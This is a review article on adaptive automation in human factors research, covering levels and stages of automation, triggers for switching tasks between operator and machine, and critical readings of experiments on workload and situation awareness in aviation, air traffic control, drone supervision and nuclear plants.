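# Adaptive automation and its effects on operator performance and situation awareness

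## What adaptive automation is and why it was proposed

Adaptive automation changes how a task is divided between a person and a machine while the task is under way. The machine makes this change automatically in response to a trigger, which may be an event in the outside world, a rise in task load, a drop in the person's performance or a bodily sign of strain. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea for aircraft cockpits in the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers have since tried it in air traffic control, industrial process control and the supervision of robots.

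In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) set up a typical case in the laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated reconnaissance mission with one drone and one robot ground vehicle. Possible targets kept appearing in the drone's view, and the participant had six seconds to zoom in on each and mark it as enemy or unknown. Meanwhile, the ground vehicle would stop at a place of interest or an obstacle and wait until the participant told it to continue or take another route. The participant also had to press a key within five seconds of receiving a message with their own call sign, and notice when an icon on the situation map occasionally moved.

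In the adaptive condition, the computer scored how well each participant noticed those map changes. An automatic target recognition program came on to help with the drone's targets only when the score fell below a threshold. The researchers used a low score as a sign that the participant was losing track of the wider scene, though they could have had the program come on when there were many targets instead.

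The same recogniser could be used in two other designs. Static automation keeps its share of the task fixed, so the recogniser would run for the whole mission. Adaptable automation changes its share only when the operator orders it, for example by pressing a button. From here on, "adaptive automation" means automation that changes its share itself.

Some writers use "adaptive" to cover adaptable automation as well. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) do so by counting an operator's command as one of several triggers. They exclude the choice between automatic and manual operation that nuclear operators have long had, because operators do not typically base that choice on their own state. Yet they include the control system of General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, where operators select manual, semi-automated or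 automatic operation. The two cases are hard to distinguish clearly. Readers assessing a claim that adaptive automation improved performance therefore need to check whether the operator or the system did the switching.

Inagaki (2003), in the handbook chapter *Adaptive Automation*, adds a different restriction, that automation is adaptive only if changes in allocation follow a rule about when they would help. For example, a crew may have set up an automatic landing when a strong wind forces the controller to send them to the opposite runway, which lacks the equipment for one. They disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand. This handover from machine to humans makes the allocation dynamic. But Inagaki does not consider it adaptive, because no criterion of performance, safety or workload governed the change, and it left the crew with more to do at a worse moment.

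### How much the machine does, and which part

"More automation" can mean two things. One is a higher level of automation, where the machine performs more of a given function. The standard scale, which Inagaki reproduces, comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978) and has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lays out all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, always at 7, on request at 8, and at its own discretion at 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human. The step from 5 to 6 matters most for authority, since up to level 5 nothing happens without the human's consent. O'Hara and Higgins use five levels for nuclear plants, from manual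 operation through operation by consent and by exception to full autonomy.

The other is the stage of automation, the kind of mental work the machine does. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, use a model with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. For example, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles has fairly high automation in the first three stages and little in the fourth, so that a human keeps control over execution. The collision-avoidance system in airliners also leaves execution to humans. It issues an instruction to climb but, as Inagaki points out, has no mechanical means of making the aircraft climb.

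In his part of Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Christopher Wickens combines level and stage into one quantity, the degree of automation, which is higher when the machine has more authority and when it performs later stages. This measure is convenient, and a later meta-analysis of what happens when automation fails relies on it, but it ranks only some pairs of systems. If one machine analyses data and the human has no say, while another only suggests an action, the definition doesn't determine which has the higher degree.

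### Overload without help, inattention with it

Mental workload is the demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity. Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will come next. For example, a drone operator might see an icon move, realise that an enemy unit is now close to the ground vehicle, and expect the vehicle to run into that unit in two minutes.

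The first reason to automate is workload. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) observe that without automation, the demands on a fighter pilot would be overwhelming at certain moments of a flight. Overload can also reduce awareness. In *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, Wong and Seet list high workload and diminished awareness together as risks for one person supervising several robots.

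But a pilot who only watches a machine fly may grow bored or complacent, lose track of the aircraft and its surroundings, and get out of practice. This loss of awareness and skill, usually called the out-of-the-loop problem, makes operators slow or wrong when they have to take over. O'Hara and Higgins cite the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. According to the accident report, they probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings.

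In a passage that Parasuraman and colleagues quote in the Navy report, McDaniel (1988) considers a critical function whose automation is not perfectly reliable. A pilot who watches it continuously can step in about one second after it fails. A pilot who is attending to something else needs several seconds because he must first work out what is going on, and in many situations the aircraft will not survive that long. The pilot therefore has to keep watching the automation, so it frees none of his attention.

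*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* states that performance suffers severely when workload is either too high or too low. A static design keeps the same division of work between operator and automation in both conditions. Inagaki illustrates the problem with an airliner's lateral and vertical navigation. Pilots usually handle both at takeoff, may automate vertical navigation in the climb, often automate both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. If the designer had to assign each function permanently, there would be four possible designs, none of them practical. A fixed division also has to suit an assumed average operator. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that this wastes the skills of superior pilots, who have spare capacity when the average pilot has none.

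The dilemma was plausible and the accidents were real, but when people began to make this argument, the laboratory evidence for the inattention half of it was thin and partly contradictory. The Navy report reviews the handful of experiments then available. Wickens and Kessel (1981) had some people steer a tracking task and others only watch it, and the watchers were slower to notice a sudden change in how the system responded. In a helicopter simulation by Bortolussi and Vidulich, automatic altitude-hold improved performance and pilots reported a low workload, but they reacted more slowly to unexpected events while hovering. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) used a sorting task and found that watchers were better at spotting wrong assignments. That result is flawed because the "automatic" run replayed each participant's own earlier choices, and people may have remembered the difficult ones. Kibbe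 and Wilson (1989) found that automation had no effect on how much people retained from a display. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the deficit might exist only in continuous tracking tasks.

### From a queue with two servers to a theory for the cockpit

Raja Parasuraman, in the 2013 history with Hancock, traces the general idea to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The specific proposal came from William Rouse, whose group at the University of Illinois was working for the US Air Force in 1974 on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. By Rouse's later account, which Inagaki quotes, the group ran into cases where the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action but the two courses conflicted. The accepted way to divide tasks between them was to consult a list, made by Paul Fitts in 1951, of what humans do better and what machines do better. The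 group found this frustrating because in many situations either could do the job acceptably, which left no clear reason to assign it permanently to one of them.

Rouse, Chu and colleagues, in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a progress report to NASA for May to October 1976, turned this into a mathematical problem. They treated the cockpit as a queue. Tasks arrive at random and wait for attention, and there are two servers, pilot and computer, who differ greatly, make mistakes, and communicate imperfectly. The question is when the second server should work. Waiting tasks cost something, running the server costs something, and so does each switch on or off. Yee-Yeen Chu searched the queueing literature for policies that minimise such costs. One result, from Blackburn (1972), concerns a single server and has a very simple form, with two numbers *M* and *m*:

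- turn the server on when more than *M* customers are in the system;
- turn it off when *m* or fewer remain.

In Blackburn's problem, *m* turns out to be either 0, meaning the server works until the queue is empty, or −1, meaning it never stops. The gap between *M* and *m* keeps the server from switching on and off with every arrival, which would raise switching costs. Designers of adaptive automation now call two such numbers the invoking and revoking thresholds, the values of the triggering measure at which help turns on and off.

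The queueing model explains why help should vary with the situation, and it accounts well for the overload half of the dilemma. It does not account for the other half, which is the central worry about automation: a pilot may perform worse after a period with little to do. In the model, a server that has been idle for ten minutes serves the next customer as well as before.

Rouse's 1988 paper presented the idea under the name adaptive aiding and argued that the machine may sometimes have to start the help itself. When people most need an aid, he wrote, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid", and someone with enough attention left to instruct and supervise it could probably do the task alone. Pilots' comments on the idea in 1974–75 ranged, Rouse recalled, from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", but by 1987 he found them "quite positive but still conservative".

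The Navy report, which Parasuraman and colleagues drafted in July 1990 and the Naval Air Warfare Center issued in July 1992, combined this proposal with the concerns about awareness. It argues mainly that automation should keep the pilot's workload near an optimum, neither too high nor too low. The pilot controls a process by hand while workload is moderate and hands it to the machine at the peak if necessary, so the pilot stays involved and in practice the rest of the time. The report also classifies the possible triggers, from tactical events to brain signals, in a scheme that later authors largely adopted. It acknowledges that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and describes its design advice as mostly armchair analysis. The Navy then paid for a programme of experiments to provide the missing evidence.

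Billings and Woods raised an early objection in 1994, arguing that a machine that changes its own behaviour may become harder to predict, as Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo acknowledge. This objection is central to the proposal because an operator who does not know what the machine is doing has lost awareness in a new way.

### Monitor, estimate, adapt

Most designs repeat a cycle in which the system monitors the operator or the task, estimates how the operator is coping, and adapts its share of the work. The Navy report takes its version from Hancock and Chignell (1988), who split the middle step in two. The system first estimates how far the workload is from the optimum, and in which direction. It then diagnoses which mental resource is under strain, since a pilot who is swamped with visual displays may still have no trouble with spoken messages. For the last step, they list three ways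 to adapt: move subtasks between human and machine, change the structure of the task, or redefine the task itself.

Let *L* be the current estimate of load, and let *L*<sub>on</sub> and *L*<sub>off</sub> be the invoking and revoking thresholds, with *L*<sub>off</sub> below *L*<sub>on</sub>. Then the simplest rule is:

- if *L* > *L*<sub>on</sub>, the machine takes the function;
- if *L* < *L*<sub>off</sub>, the human gets it back;
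- in between, whoever has it keeps it.

Inagaki writes such rules as if–then statements and notes that a computer could in principle run them without the operator's help. The rule in the drone experiment has the same form, but it replaces *L* with a measure of performance and reverses the inequality, because a low score means trouble. When the trigger is an outside event, the system makes no estimate. The designer has assumed in advance that the event will overload the operator, which makes the system simple to build but unable to detect when the operator is coping well.

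The loop also changes its own input, because the operator's load should fall once the machine takes over a function. With a single threshold, the help would then stop, the load would rise, and the help would start again. The solution, as in a household thermostat, is to leave a gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping the help.

### Measuring awareness and workload

An experiment needs measurements of both quantities, while an adaptive system that reacts to the operator's state needs a measurement of at least one of them during the task. A measure that is adequate for an experiment may therefore not work in an adaptive system.

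The best-known test of situation awareness is freeze-and-query. The experimenter halts the simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks questions about the three parts of Endsley's definition, which are perception (where is the drone?), comprehension (which unit threatens it?) and projection (what will it reach next?). Comparing the answers with the simulator's records gives an objective score, but the freeze interrupts the task, and the blank screens make it a test of memory. An operator who knows where on the display to find a fact but has not memorized it scores as unaware. Parasuraman and colleagues avoided the freeze in their drone study by putting yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ground vehicle had needed rerouting, into the stream of messages. Their questions covered perception and comprehension but not projection.

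Another measure of situation awareness is how well people detect changes on a map, which a computer can score during the mission. In a study by Durlach (2004), which the drone researchers cite, detection of moved icons on a military map fell from 79 to 37 percent when a distracting event, such as a closing window, coincided with the move. Experimenters can also ask people to rate their own awareness, but they will not know about anything they missed.

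Self-ratings make more sense for workload, since the feeling of strain is part of what is being measured. The most common instrument is NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Experimenters combine the six ratings into one score, often giving more weight to the scales that the person considers most important. People normally fill it in after a period of work, so the score covers the whole period and cannot show a peak within it.

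A secondary task can measure an operator's workload. The operator does a small extra job, such as pressing a key at each tone, with whatever attention the main task leaves over. Slow or missed responses mean the operator has little spare capacity. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues judged the variants of this method the most reliable workload measures available, though they add to the load they measure. Performance on the main task is a poorer guide, because a skilled operator can keep it steady for a long time through great effort. Physiological signals can be recorded continuously and need no response from the operator, which makes them attractive for a system that must make decisions from moment to moment.

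### What to compare an adaptive system with

Suppose operators do well with adaptive automation. Better than what? Experimenters have four main comparisons at their disposal, and they answer different questions.

In the manual condition, the operator gets no help. The Illinois group planned to start with this condition in 1976, using a simulated flight in which the pilot had to steer and deal with failing subsystems, at two levels of flying difficulty and three rates of failure. If operators perform better with adaptive help than with none, then help is worth having, but static help might have worked just as well.

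The second comparison is with static automation. The Illinois group planned this too, using a simple aid that would follow the same policy in every situation. The drone study made both comparisons. Participants detected more map changes, had better situation awareness and had a lower workload with either kind of automation than with none, and they did better with adaptive than static automation on map changes and workload. The advantage over static automation is of practical interest because designers usually have to choose between the two, but its cause is unclear. The static group had the recogniser throughout, while the adaptive group had it only after a poor score, so the groups differed in how much help they got, whether the help ever changed, and whether it came when they needed it. The advantage may come from periods of manual work keeping people alert, regardless of when those periods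 occur.

Comparing adaptive automation with randomly timed automation tests whether the timing of the help matters. In the random condition, the automation switches on and off at random moments but runs for the same total time as in the adaptive condition. If the adaptive group still performs better, neither the amount of help nor the switching alone can explain the difference. However, a random schedule may divide the help into more and shorter periods than the adaptive system would, and frequent switching could itself harm performance.

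Yoked control closes this gap. The experimenter pairs each participant with someone in the adaptive group and replays that person's schedule of help, so both get help at the same times and for the same length of time. Only the adaptive participant's help depends on their own state. This is the cleanest test of whether measuring the operator adds any benefit, but it can mislead in two directions. If scripted peaks in the scenario strain everybody at once, the partner's schedule will fit the yoked participant rather well, and the comparison will understate that benefit. If people differ widely, the yoked participant may lose help in the middle of a crisis, and part of the adaptive group's lead will then come from the harm of badly timed switches. Separating that harm from a real benefit requires a manual or static group in the same experiment.

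## Which part of the task the machine takes over

Most research on adaptive automation concerns who performs a function, but a system can adapt in other ways too. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, sort the possible changes into four kinds:

- Who performs a function. A system that Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) outlined classifies routine targets itself, and switches to manual operation when it has difficulty identifying one.
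- When tasks are done. Alerting systems in airliners hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing, so that pilots deal with them later.
- How machine and user communicate. The Communications Scheduler, a system for soldiers, normally delivers messages as they arrive. When the soldier's workload is high, it holds them until the soldier asks.
- What information the user sees. A car's map can show more detail in slow city driving and a wider area on the motorway.

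One system may combine several of these. The Communications Scheduler also takes over sorting messages and changes the order in which it displays them. Designers rarely let a machine change its style of interaction, such as whether it waits for permission, because operators learn how a machine behaves and a change can confuse them.

### Helping with a task, taking it over, giving it back

A machine can help with part of a task, which Feigh and colleagues call sharing, or take on the whole task, which they call offloading. Inagaki similarly distinguishes sharing control from trading it. Suppose an operator drives a robot while watching a map for changes. A tone that sounds at every change is an example of sharing, since the operator still has to find out what changed. An autopilot that steers the robot is an example of offloading.

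Operators still have work to do whether they share a task with the machine or offload it. Sharing adds work because the operator has to monitor the machine's part, communicate with the machine and coordinate its part with their own. Offloading needs less coordination, but the operator usually remains responsible for the result. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites research showing that people do better if they keep some awareness of a subtask even when a machine does all of it.

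Giving work back to the operator is a separate design decision. If the system returns a function to keep an idle operator in practice, the designer wants workload to rise, so an experiment can't count the rise as a failure. The designers of the highly automated NuScale reactor, whom O'Hara and Higgins interviewed, planned for operators to occasionally do some normally automated tasks by hand to keep up their skills. Operators may also want work back because they have information the machine lacks, such as that a piece of equipment is about to return from maintenance.

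### Help at each of the four stages

*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) compared adaptive help at each stage of a simplified air traffic task. Later authors usually cite the team's 2005 article in *Human Factors*, which uses the same task and reaches the same conclusion.

Forty students took part, eight in each of five groups. Aircraft flew towards an airport at the centre of a radar screen, and each student had to clear them for landing before they arrived or collided. An aircraft took one to two minutes to reach the centre. Most of the screen was hidden, so the student searched for aircraft by moving a small window across it. Clicking on an aircraft opened a communication link, which took about 7 seconds, and a second click issued the clearance, which took about 23 seconds.

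Four groups had help that switched on and off, each at a different stage:

- Acquiring information: the computer moved the window in an inward spiral and could lock it onto an aircraft.
- Analysing information: a table listed all the aircraft in random order, with their speed, distance and any risk of collision.
- Choosing an action: a table listed the aircraft in order of priority, with those on a collision course at the top.
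- Carrying out the action: a single click opened the link, and the clearance followed automatically.

The fifth group worked by hand throughout.

Each student's score on a secondary task determined when help switched on and off. A pointer on a second screen kept drifting out of a green zone, and the student pressed keys to bring it back. During training, the researchers recorded the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of each student's score on this task. In the two 20-minute trials, help came on when the score fell below *m* − *s* and went off when it rose above *m* + *s*, but it could switch only at the end of a full minute. Students got no warning of a switch and did not know that an experimenter made each one by hand.

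While the automation was on, students with automated actions appeared to clear the largest share of aircraft, but the differences between groups were only marginally significant (p < 0.1). There was stronger evidence from the periods when it was off. In the second trial, students who sometimes had automated actions did significantly better by hand than those who had always worked by hand.

Students did significantly better on the gauge with help in acquiring information or carrying out actions than with help in analysis. Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to changing automation of perception and action than of analysis and decisions. The results support this for analysis, but the evidence is much weaker for decisions, where gauge scores showed no significant disadvantage. The researchers had also expected adaptive help with decisions to manage workload less well than adaptive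 help with acquiring information, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how long the help was on or how often it switched. Overall workload ratings didn't differ between groups either.

The comparison was also uneven, because students with help in analysis or decisions had six aircraft on the screen at a time, while those with help in acquiring information or carrying out actions had five. The researchers chose these numbers to equalise workload, based on ratings from four participants in a pilot study.

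Help with analysis failed, adding to the load it was supposed to relieve. The switching rule assumed that the gauge score would recover once help came on, but these students did worse on the gauge with the table than without it. Once the table had appeared, their score seldom rose far enough to remove it. The table also seldom appeared in the first place, because their training average included minutes with the table, which had lowered the threshold for invoking it.

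The likely reason is that the table gave operators more to read when their eyes were already busy. Moving the window automatically, or saving a click, removed work and added little. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of which stage was automated from the effect of how the screen presented the help, and spoken advice about priorities might have worked better than a table. Kaber, Perry and colleagues (2006) later automated the same four stages in a similar task and also measured situation awareness.

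Kaber and colleagues give another reason to expect trouble when the machine takes over decisions. Adaptive automation may seem unreliable to an operator who gets no notice of switches, and Crocoll and Coury (1990) found that people using unreliable automation did better with information alone than with recommended decisions. The analogy is loose, though, because a missing recommendation does not mislead people as a wrong one does.

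A study by Hilburn and colleagues (1997) favours adaptive help with decisions. They gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft and advised how to resolve them. According to the NASA report, mental workload rose least when the aid came on only in heavy traffic, rather than always or never. Hilburn reports in *Dynamic decision aiding* that pupil diameter, which increases with mental effort, was about the same in heavy traffic with permanent help as with none. These controllers may have benefited because they already knew how to judge a conflict, while the students had under an hour of practice at the whole task.

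### Does help have to match the overload?

Perhaps no stage of a task is always the best one to automate, and automation helps when it relieves whichever mental capacity is overloaded. This idea comes from Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that seeing, hearing and acting draw on partly separate capacities. In one of his early experiments, people got worse at tracking a target by hand when they had a second manual task, but not when they had to watch for a visual signal. If an operator has too much to watch, automating manual work should help little.

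A mismatch could even raise workload. Noticing each switch and adjusting to it takes attention, and the automation frees only capacity the operator already had to spare. If the automation presents its output through the overloaded sense, as with the table in the air traffic task, it adds to the load directly.

In *What to Automate*, Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this with 60 students who operated a simulated ground vehicle. Each student drove along a set route, clicked on enemies in the vehicle's video feed, and reported when icons on a map appeared, disappeared or moved. Monitoring the map was the hard part, so 31 students received matched help, a tone that sounded whenever the map changed but didn't indicate the kind of change. The other 29 received mismatched help, with the computer driving for them.

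The map task alternated between easy and hard periods. In easy periods there were about four changes a minute among some eight icons, and in hard periods ten a minute among 24, with fewer icons changing each time. Every student completed four 24-minute runs, two with static help that stayed on throughout and two with adaptive help that followed the demand. The mean results were:

| Measure | Tone, static | Tone, adaptive | Driving aid, static | Driving aid, adaptive |
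|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes identified (%) | 59.7 | 50.3 | 43.3 | 40.8 |
| Threats detected (%) | 71.6 | 77.2 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Rated effort (0–100) | 72.8 | 75.1 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Rated time pressure (0–100) | 64.6 | 65.3 | 53.2 | 48.5 |
| Heart rate variability, change from rest | −2.1 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 11.2 |

The tone helped students identify map changes, as intended. Averaged over static and adaptive runs, students with the tone identified 55 percent of the changes, while those with the driving aid identified 42 percent. The tone did not significantly affect threat detection, although the researchers had hoped it would free some attention for that task.

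However, the matched help went with a higher workload. Students with the tone reported significantly more effort and time pressure, and their heart rate variability, which falls as workload rises, was lower than in the driving-aid group. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the tone made students aware of every change they missed, so they tried harder.

Their claim that mismatched help raises workload rests on a narrower comparison. Heart rate variability was lower in adaptive than in static runs with the driving aid, which indicates more workload, and higher with the tone, which indicates less. The researchers infer that switching the tone to follow demand relieved the students, while switching the driving aid only distracted them. The questionnaires don't show this pattern, and with the driving aid the average rating of time pressure was lower in adaptive runs, though not significantly.

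The time each aid was on could explain the heart data equally well and more simply. Adaptive help was on for half as long as static help. If the tone makes people work harder and the driving aid lets them relax, then halving the time they are on should lower workload with the tone and raise it with the driving aid, whether or not either aid matches the demand. Having the tone on for less time would also explain why students identified fewer map changes in the adaptive runs.

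The schedule makes it hard to attribute any effect to the timing of the help. The researchers delayed every switch by three minutes, to imitate the time a system might need to detect a change in the operator's state, but demand usually changed every six minutes. This meant adaptive help was on for half the time in both hard and easy periods, so it was no more likely to be present when the student needed it. O'Hara and Higgins's summary that matched adaptive help outperformed static help holds only for detecting threats. Static help was clearly better on map changes, the task that the tone supported.

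Low workload in the driving-aid group may not have been beneficial. Steering was the only continuous activity in the mission, so without it the students only had to watch for signals. High heart rate variability can indicate relief from workload or inattention, and Taylor and colleagues take it here as evidence that the students had disengaged from the task.

Despite these problems, a modest version of the matching idea still holds. Help aimed at the wrong demand brings little benefit, and Taylor and colleagues cite a similar result from Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), whose steering aid improved driving but hardly helped with a listening task. It is less certain that a mismatch does harm. The best evidence here is that the table in the air traffic experiment made performance on another visual task worse.

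### Moving between information and advice

A system can also change which stage of the task it helps with. McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2005), in an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, had participants pick out the most dangerous enemy units in a simulated battle and choose a friendly unit to engage each one. The automation supplied information in some segments and supported the decision in others, and in some the participants worked by hand.

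Participants made more accurate decisions with decision automation if they had first completed a segment with information automation. The decision automation was imperfect, and judging the enemy units for themselves beforehand may have made people better at noticing bad advice. The segments followed a fixed schedule, so this was not strictly adaptive automation, but the result suggests that a system designed to recommend decisions might work better if it supplies only information at first.

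### How many arrangements an operator can follow

O'Hara and Higgins call each division of work between operator and machine a configuration. A system that can switch *n* functions on and off independently has 2<sup>*n*</sup> configurations. Switching all four kinds of help from the air traffic task independently would give 16, but each student in that experiment had to deal with only two.

Flight management systems, the computers that guide an airliner along its route, have many modes that divide the work differently. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) found that pilots have difficulty keeping track of which mode is in effect and who is responsible for what. Mosier and colleagues (2013), as summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, report that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often don't know that one has happened. Multiple modes also make automation-related errors more likely.

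More options can still help. In Shaw and colleagues' (2010) experiment, students controlling three drones performed better when they could choose among three levels of automation than when they had two. But they ordered every change themselves, so they had less reason to lose track of the current level. Ting and colleagues (2010) tested a simulated cabin air system that switched among five degrees of automation according to signals from the operator's heart and brain. Performance was better than with a non-adaptive system. The degrees differed in how many settings, such as oxygen and temperature, the machine controlled. An operator can probably follow five steps along one scale more easily than five unrelated modes.

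None of this establishes a maximum number of configurations. Two or three are a cautious choice when the machine does the switching, and a few more may be manageable if they form an obvious sequence. Fixing them in advance lets operators train for each one. Operators could match the situation more closely by assembling their own during the task, but this takes effort at a busy time, and no training could cover every combination.

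## Switching on events, task load or measured performance

After deciding what the machine can take over, a designer must choose what the system will measure and which measurements will trigger a switch. Outside events and task load are usually the easiest to measure, but neither shows how well the operator is coping. The operator's performance shows more, but the system can only measure it after the operator has acted.

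### Outside events

The simplest rule is that the operator keeps a function until a certain event occurs, and then the machine takes it over. Parasuraman and colleagues call this critical-event logic in their 1992 Navy report. They give the example of a "pop-up" weapon delivery, whose first step could switch on all of the aircraft's defences. This rule doesn't require sensors on the pilot or a model of how pilots behave.

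The report takes from Barnes and Grossman (1985) three versions of this logic, which differ in how much the machine does after the event:

- Emergency logic: the machine carries out the whole response without the pilot, for example when it detects a surface-to-air missile within a critical range.
- Executive logic: the machine does everything that leads up to the decision, and the pilot makes the decision.
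- Automated display logic: the machine handles the less important displays, so that the pilot can concentrate on the most important tasks.

Aegis, the air defence system on US Navy warships, already worked in a similar way when the report appeared. The ship's commander sets its rules before combat to suit the local situation. In one mode, the operators control everything. In another, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but an operator has to press the fire button. In the third, for attacks that leave no time for a human to react, the system launches the defence itself. The rule base is deliberately small so that the mission planner can understand what the rules will do. Even so, Parasuraman and colleagues warn that the rules might interact in unforeseen ways.

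Such rules reduce workload by moving decisions from the battle to the planning stage. However, they work only for events that someone has anticipated. Operators are most likely to need help in unforeseen emergencies, which do not trigger the automation.

An event can also shift work either to the automation or to the operators. O'Hara and Higgins describe an automatic response planned for the NuScale nuclear plant as of 2016. When a reactor trips (shuts down automatically), the alarm system silences that unit's alarms and the large overview display switches to information about the cause, so the operators have less to read at a busy time. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, however, a reactor trip or turbine trip makes the control system return to manual operation. There are good reasons for wanting human judgement when a plant behaves abnormally, but this rule gives the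 operators extra work just when the plant has changed, much as in Inagaki's example of the crew who had to abandon an automatic landing.

The main weakness of event rules is that they don't account for differences between operators. A pilot who has been expecting a missile for ten minutes gets the same help as one who is dealing with an engine fire when the missile appears.

### Takeovers that last a few seconds

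Treating all operators alike does little harm when an event is so dangerous that almost anyone would want the machine to act. Two systems now in service respond to such events. The automatic ground collision avoidance system in the F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is almost out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Automatic emergency braking in cars monitors the distance to an obstacle ahead and how fast the car is closing on it, and applies the brakes if a crash is imminent and the driver has not done enough to avoid it.

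Both count as adaptive automation, although neither needs an estimate of workload. The same rule applies whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at a target.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), whose analysis O'Hara and Higgins summarise, distinguish two errors that a machine might detect in such situations: an alpha error, in which the operator fails to make a needed response, and a beta error, in which the operator does something inappropriate. Emergency braking mostly deals with alpha errors, while a car that stops its driver from steering into another vehicle deals with beta errors. Operators may be more reluctant to accept being stopped from doing what they want. Inagaki and Sheridan also point out that a person can understand the situation accurately and still lack the time to act. This matters to the case for takeovers because better displays or a more alert driver would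 not help then.

In an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Itoh and Inagaki (2014) tested protection against a beta error. Skilled drivers in a moving simulator sometimes tried to change lanes when another car was in the way. The trigger combined the distance to that car with how far the driver had turned the wheel towards it. The system then sounded an alert, stiffened the steering wheel, or took over the steering and moved the car to a safe position. Taking over worked best, and the two milder responses gave similar results. The experiment had a condition without any help but none with static help, so it shows the value of strong intervention but not of adaptation.

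The difficult choice in all these systems is when to intervene. A system that waits until the last possible moment will seldom interrupt someone who was about to act, but it has little time left to prevent a crash. Intervening earlier prevents more crashes but also causes more unwanted activations, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and drivers routinely approach stationary cars. Designers therefore need to know the number of unwanted activations as well as the number of accidents prevented. Even excellent results on both would mainly support letting a machine act in an emergency that lasts seconds. They would be little evidence for the original proposal, in which work passes back and forth between operator and machine over hours to keep the operator's workload near an optimum.

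### Task load

Task load is the amount of work the situation presents, such as the number of aircraft in a sector, targets on a screen or vehicles under one person's control. If *n* is the current count and *N* the invoking threshold, the rule is:

- if *n* ≥ *N*, the machine helps;
- if *n* < *N*, the operator works alone.

The computer usually has the count already, so the rule is as easy to implement as an event rule. It can also switch as soon as work arrives, before the operator makes any mistakes.

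A count is only a stand-in for workload, as O'Hara and Higgins acknowledge. Hancock and Chignell's 1988 model, which the Navy report sets out, helps to explain why. In this model, workload depends jointly on how far the operator feels from the goal, how much time is left to reach it, and how much effort reaching it in that time would take. A count of targets partly reflects the perceived distance from the goal but doesn't measure the operator's effort. Hancock and colleagues (1989) tested the model with a task in which people had to hit targets of changing size, and both performance and workload ratings fitted its predictions fairly well.

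People also manage their own load by planning ahead, reordering tasks and putting some off. An air traffic controller who resolved a conflict five minutes ago has as many aircraft on the screen as one who did not, but less left to do. Work also does not always grow in proportion to the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs that could conflict and twenty form 190, so doubling the traffic more than quadruples the pairs to consider.

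The best result for a load trigger comes from the 1997 study by Hilburn and colleagues. Experienced controllers' workload rose least when a decision aid came on only in heavy traffic. A traffic count may have worked well because trained controllers probably differ less than novices in how much traffic they can handle, so one threshold is more likely to suit them all.

Results with students have been mixed. In an experiment by Cosenzo and colleagues (2010), which O'Hara and Higgins summarise, students ran reconnaissance missions with a simulated ground vehicle, looking for threats and for changes on a map. They worked by hand, with static automation, or with automation whose level depended on the total number of targets on the display. The results depended on whether the load was rising or falling:

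- When the load rose, threat detection suffered less in the manual and adaptive conditions than with static automation. Awareness of the situation was better with either kind of automation than by hand.
- When the load fell, threat detection was best in the adaptive condition, and awareness did not differ.
- Detection of map changes and ratings of workload did not differ in either case. The researchers thought that even the easy periods may have been too demanding for workload to show a difference.

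The first of these findings is a little surprising, because adaptive help was no better than no help at limiting the drop in threat detection. The manual and adaptive conditions presumably both had less automation before the load rose. The result therefore fits the argument that a period of manual work leaves people better prepared at least as well as it fits the argument that help should arrive when the load peaks.

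The trigger is also uncertain. In *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, a master's thesis for the US Air Force, Miller (2013) describes the same experiment but writes that the experimenter judged how well each operator detected map changes. If that is right, the trigger was performance, judged by a person instead of a computer. In a less encouraging follow-up, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that higher levels of automation helped whatever the load, but that switching made performance worse when the load was high, which they attributed to distraction.

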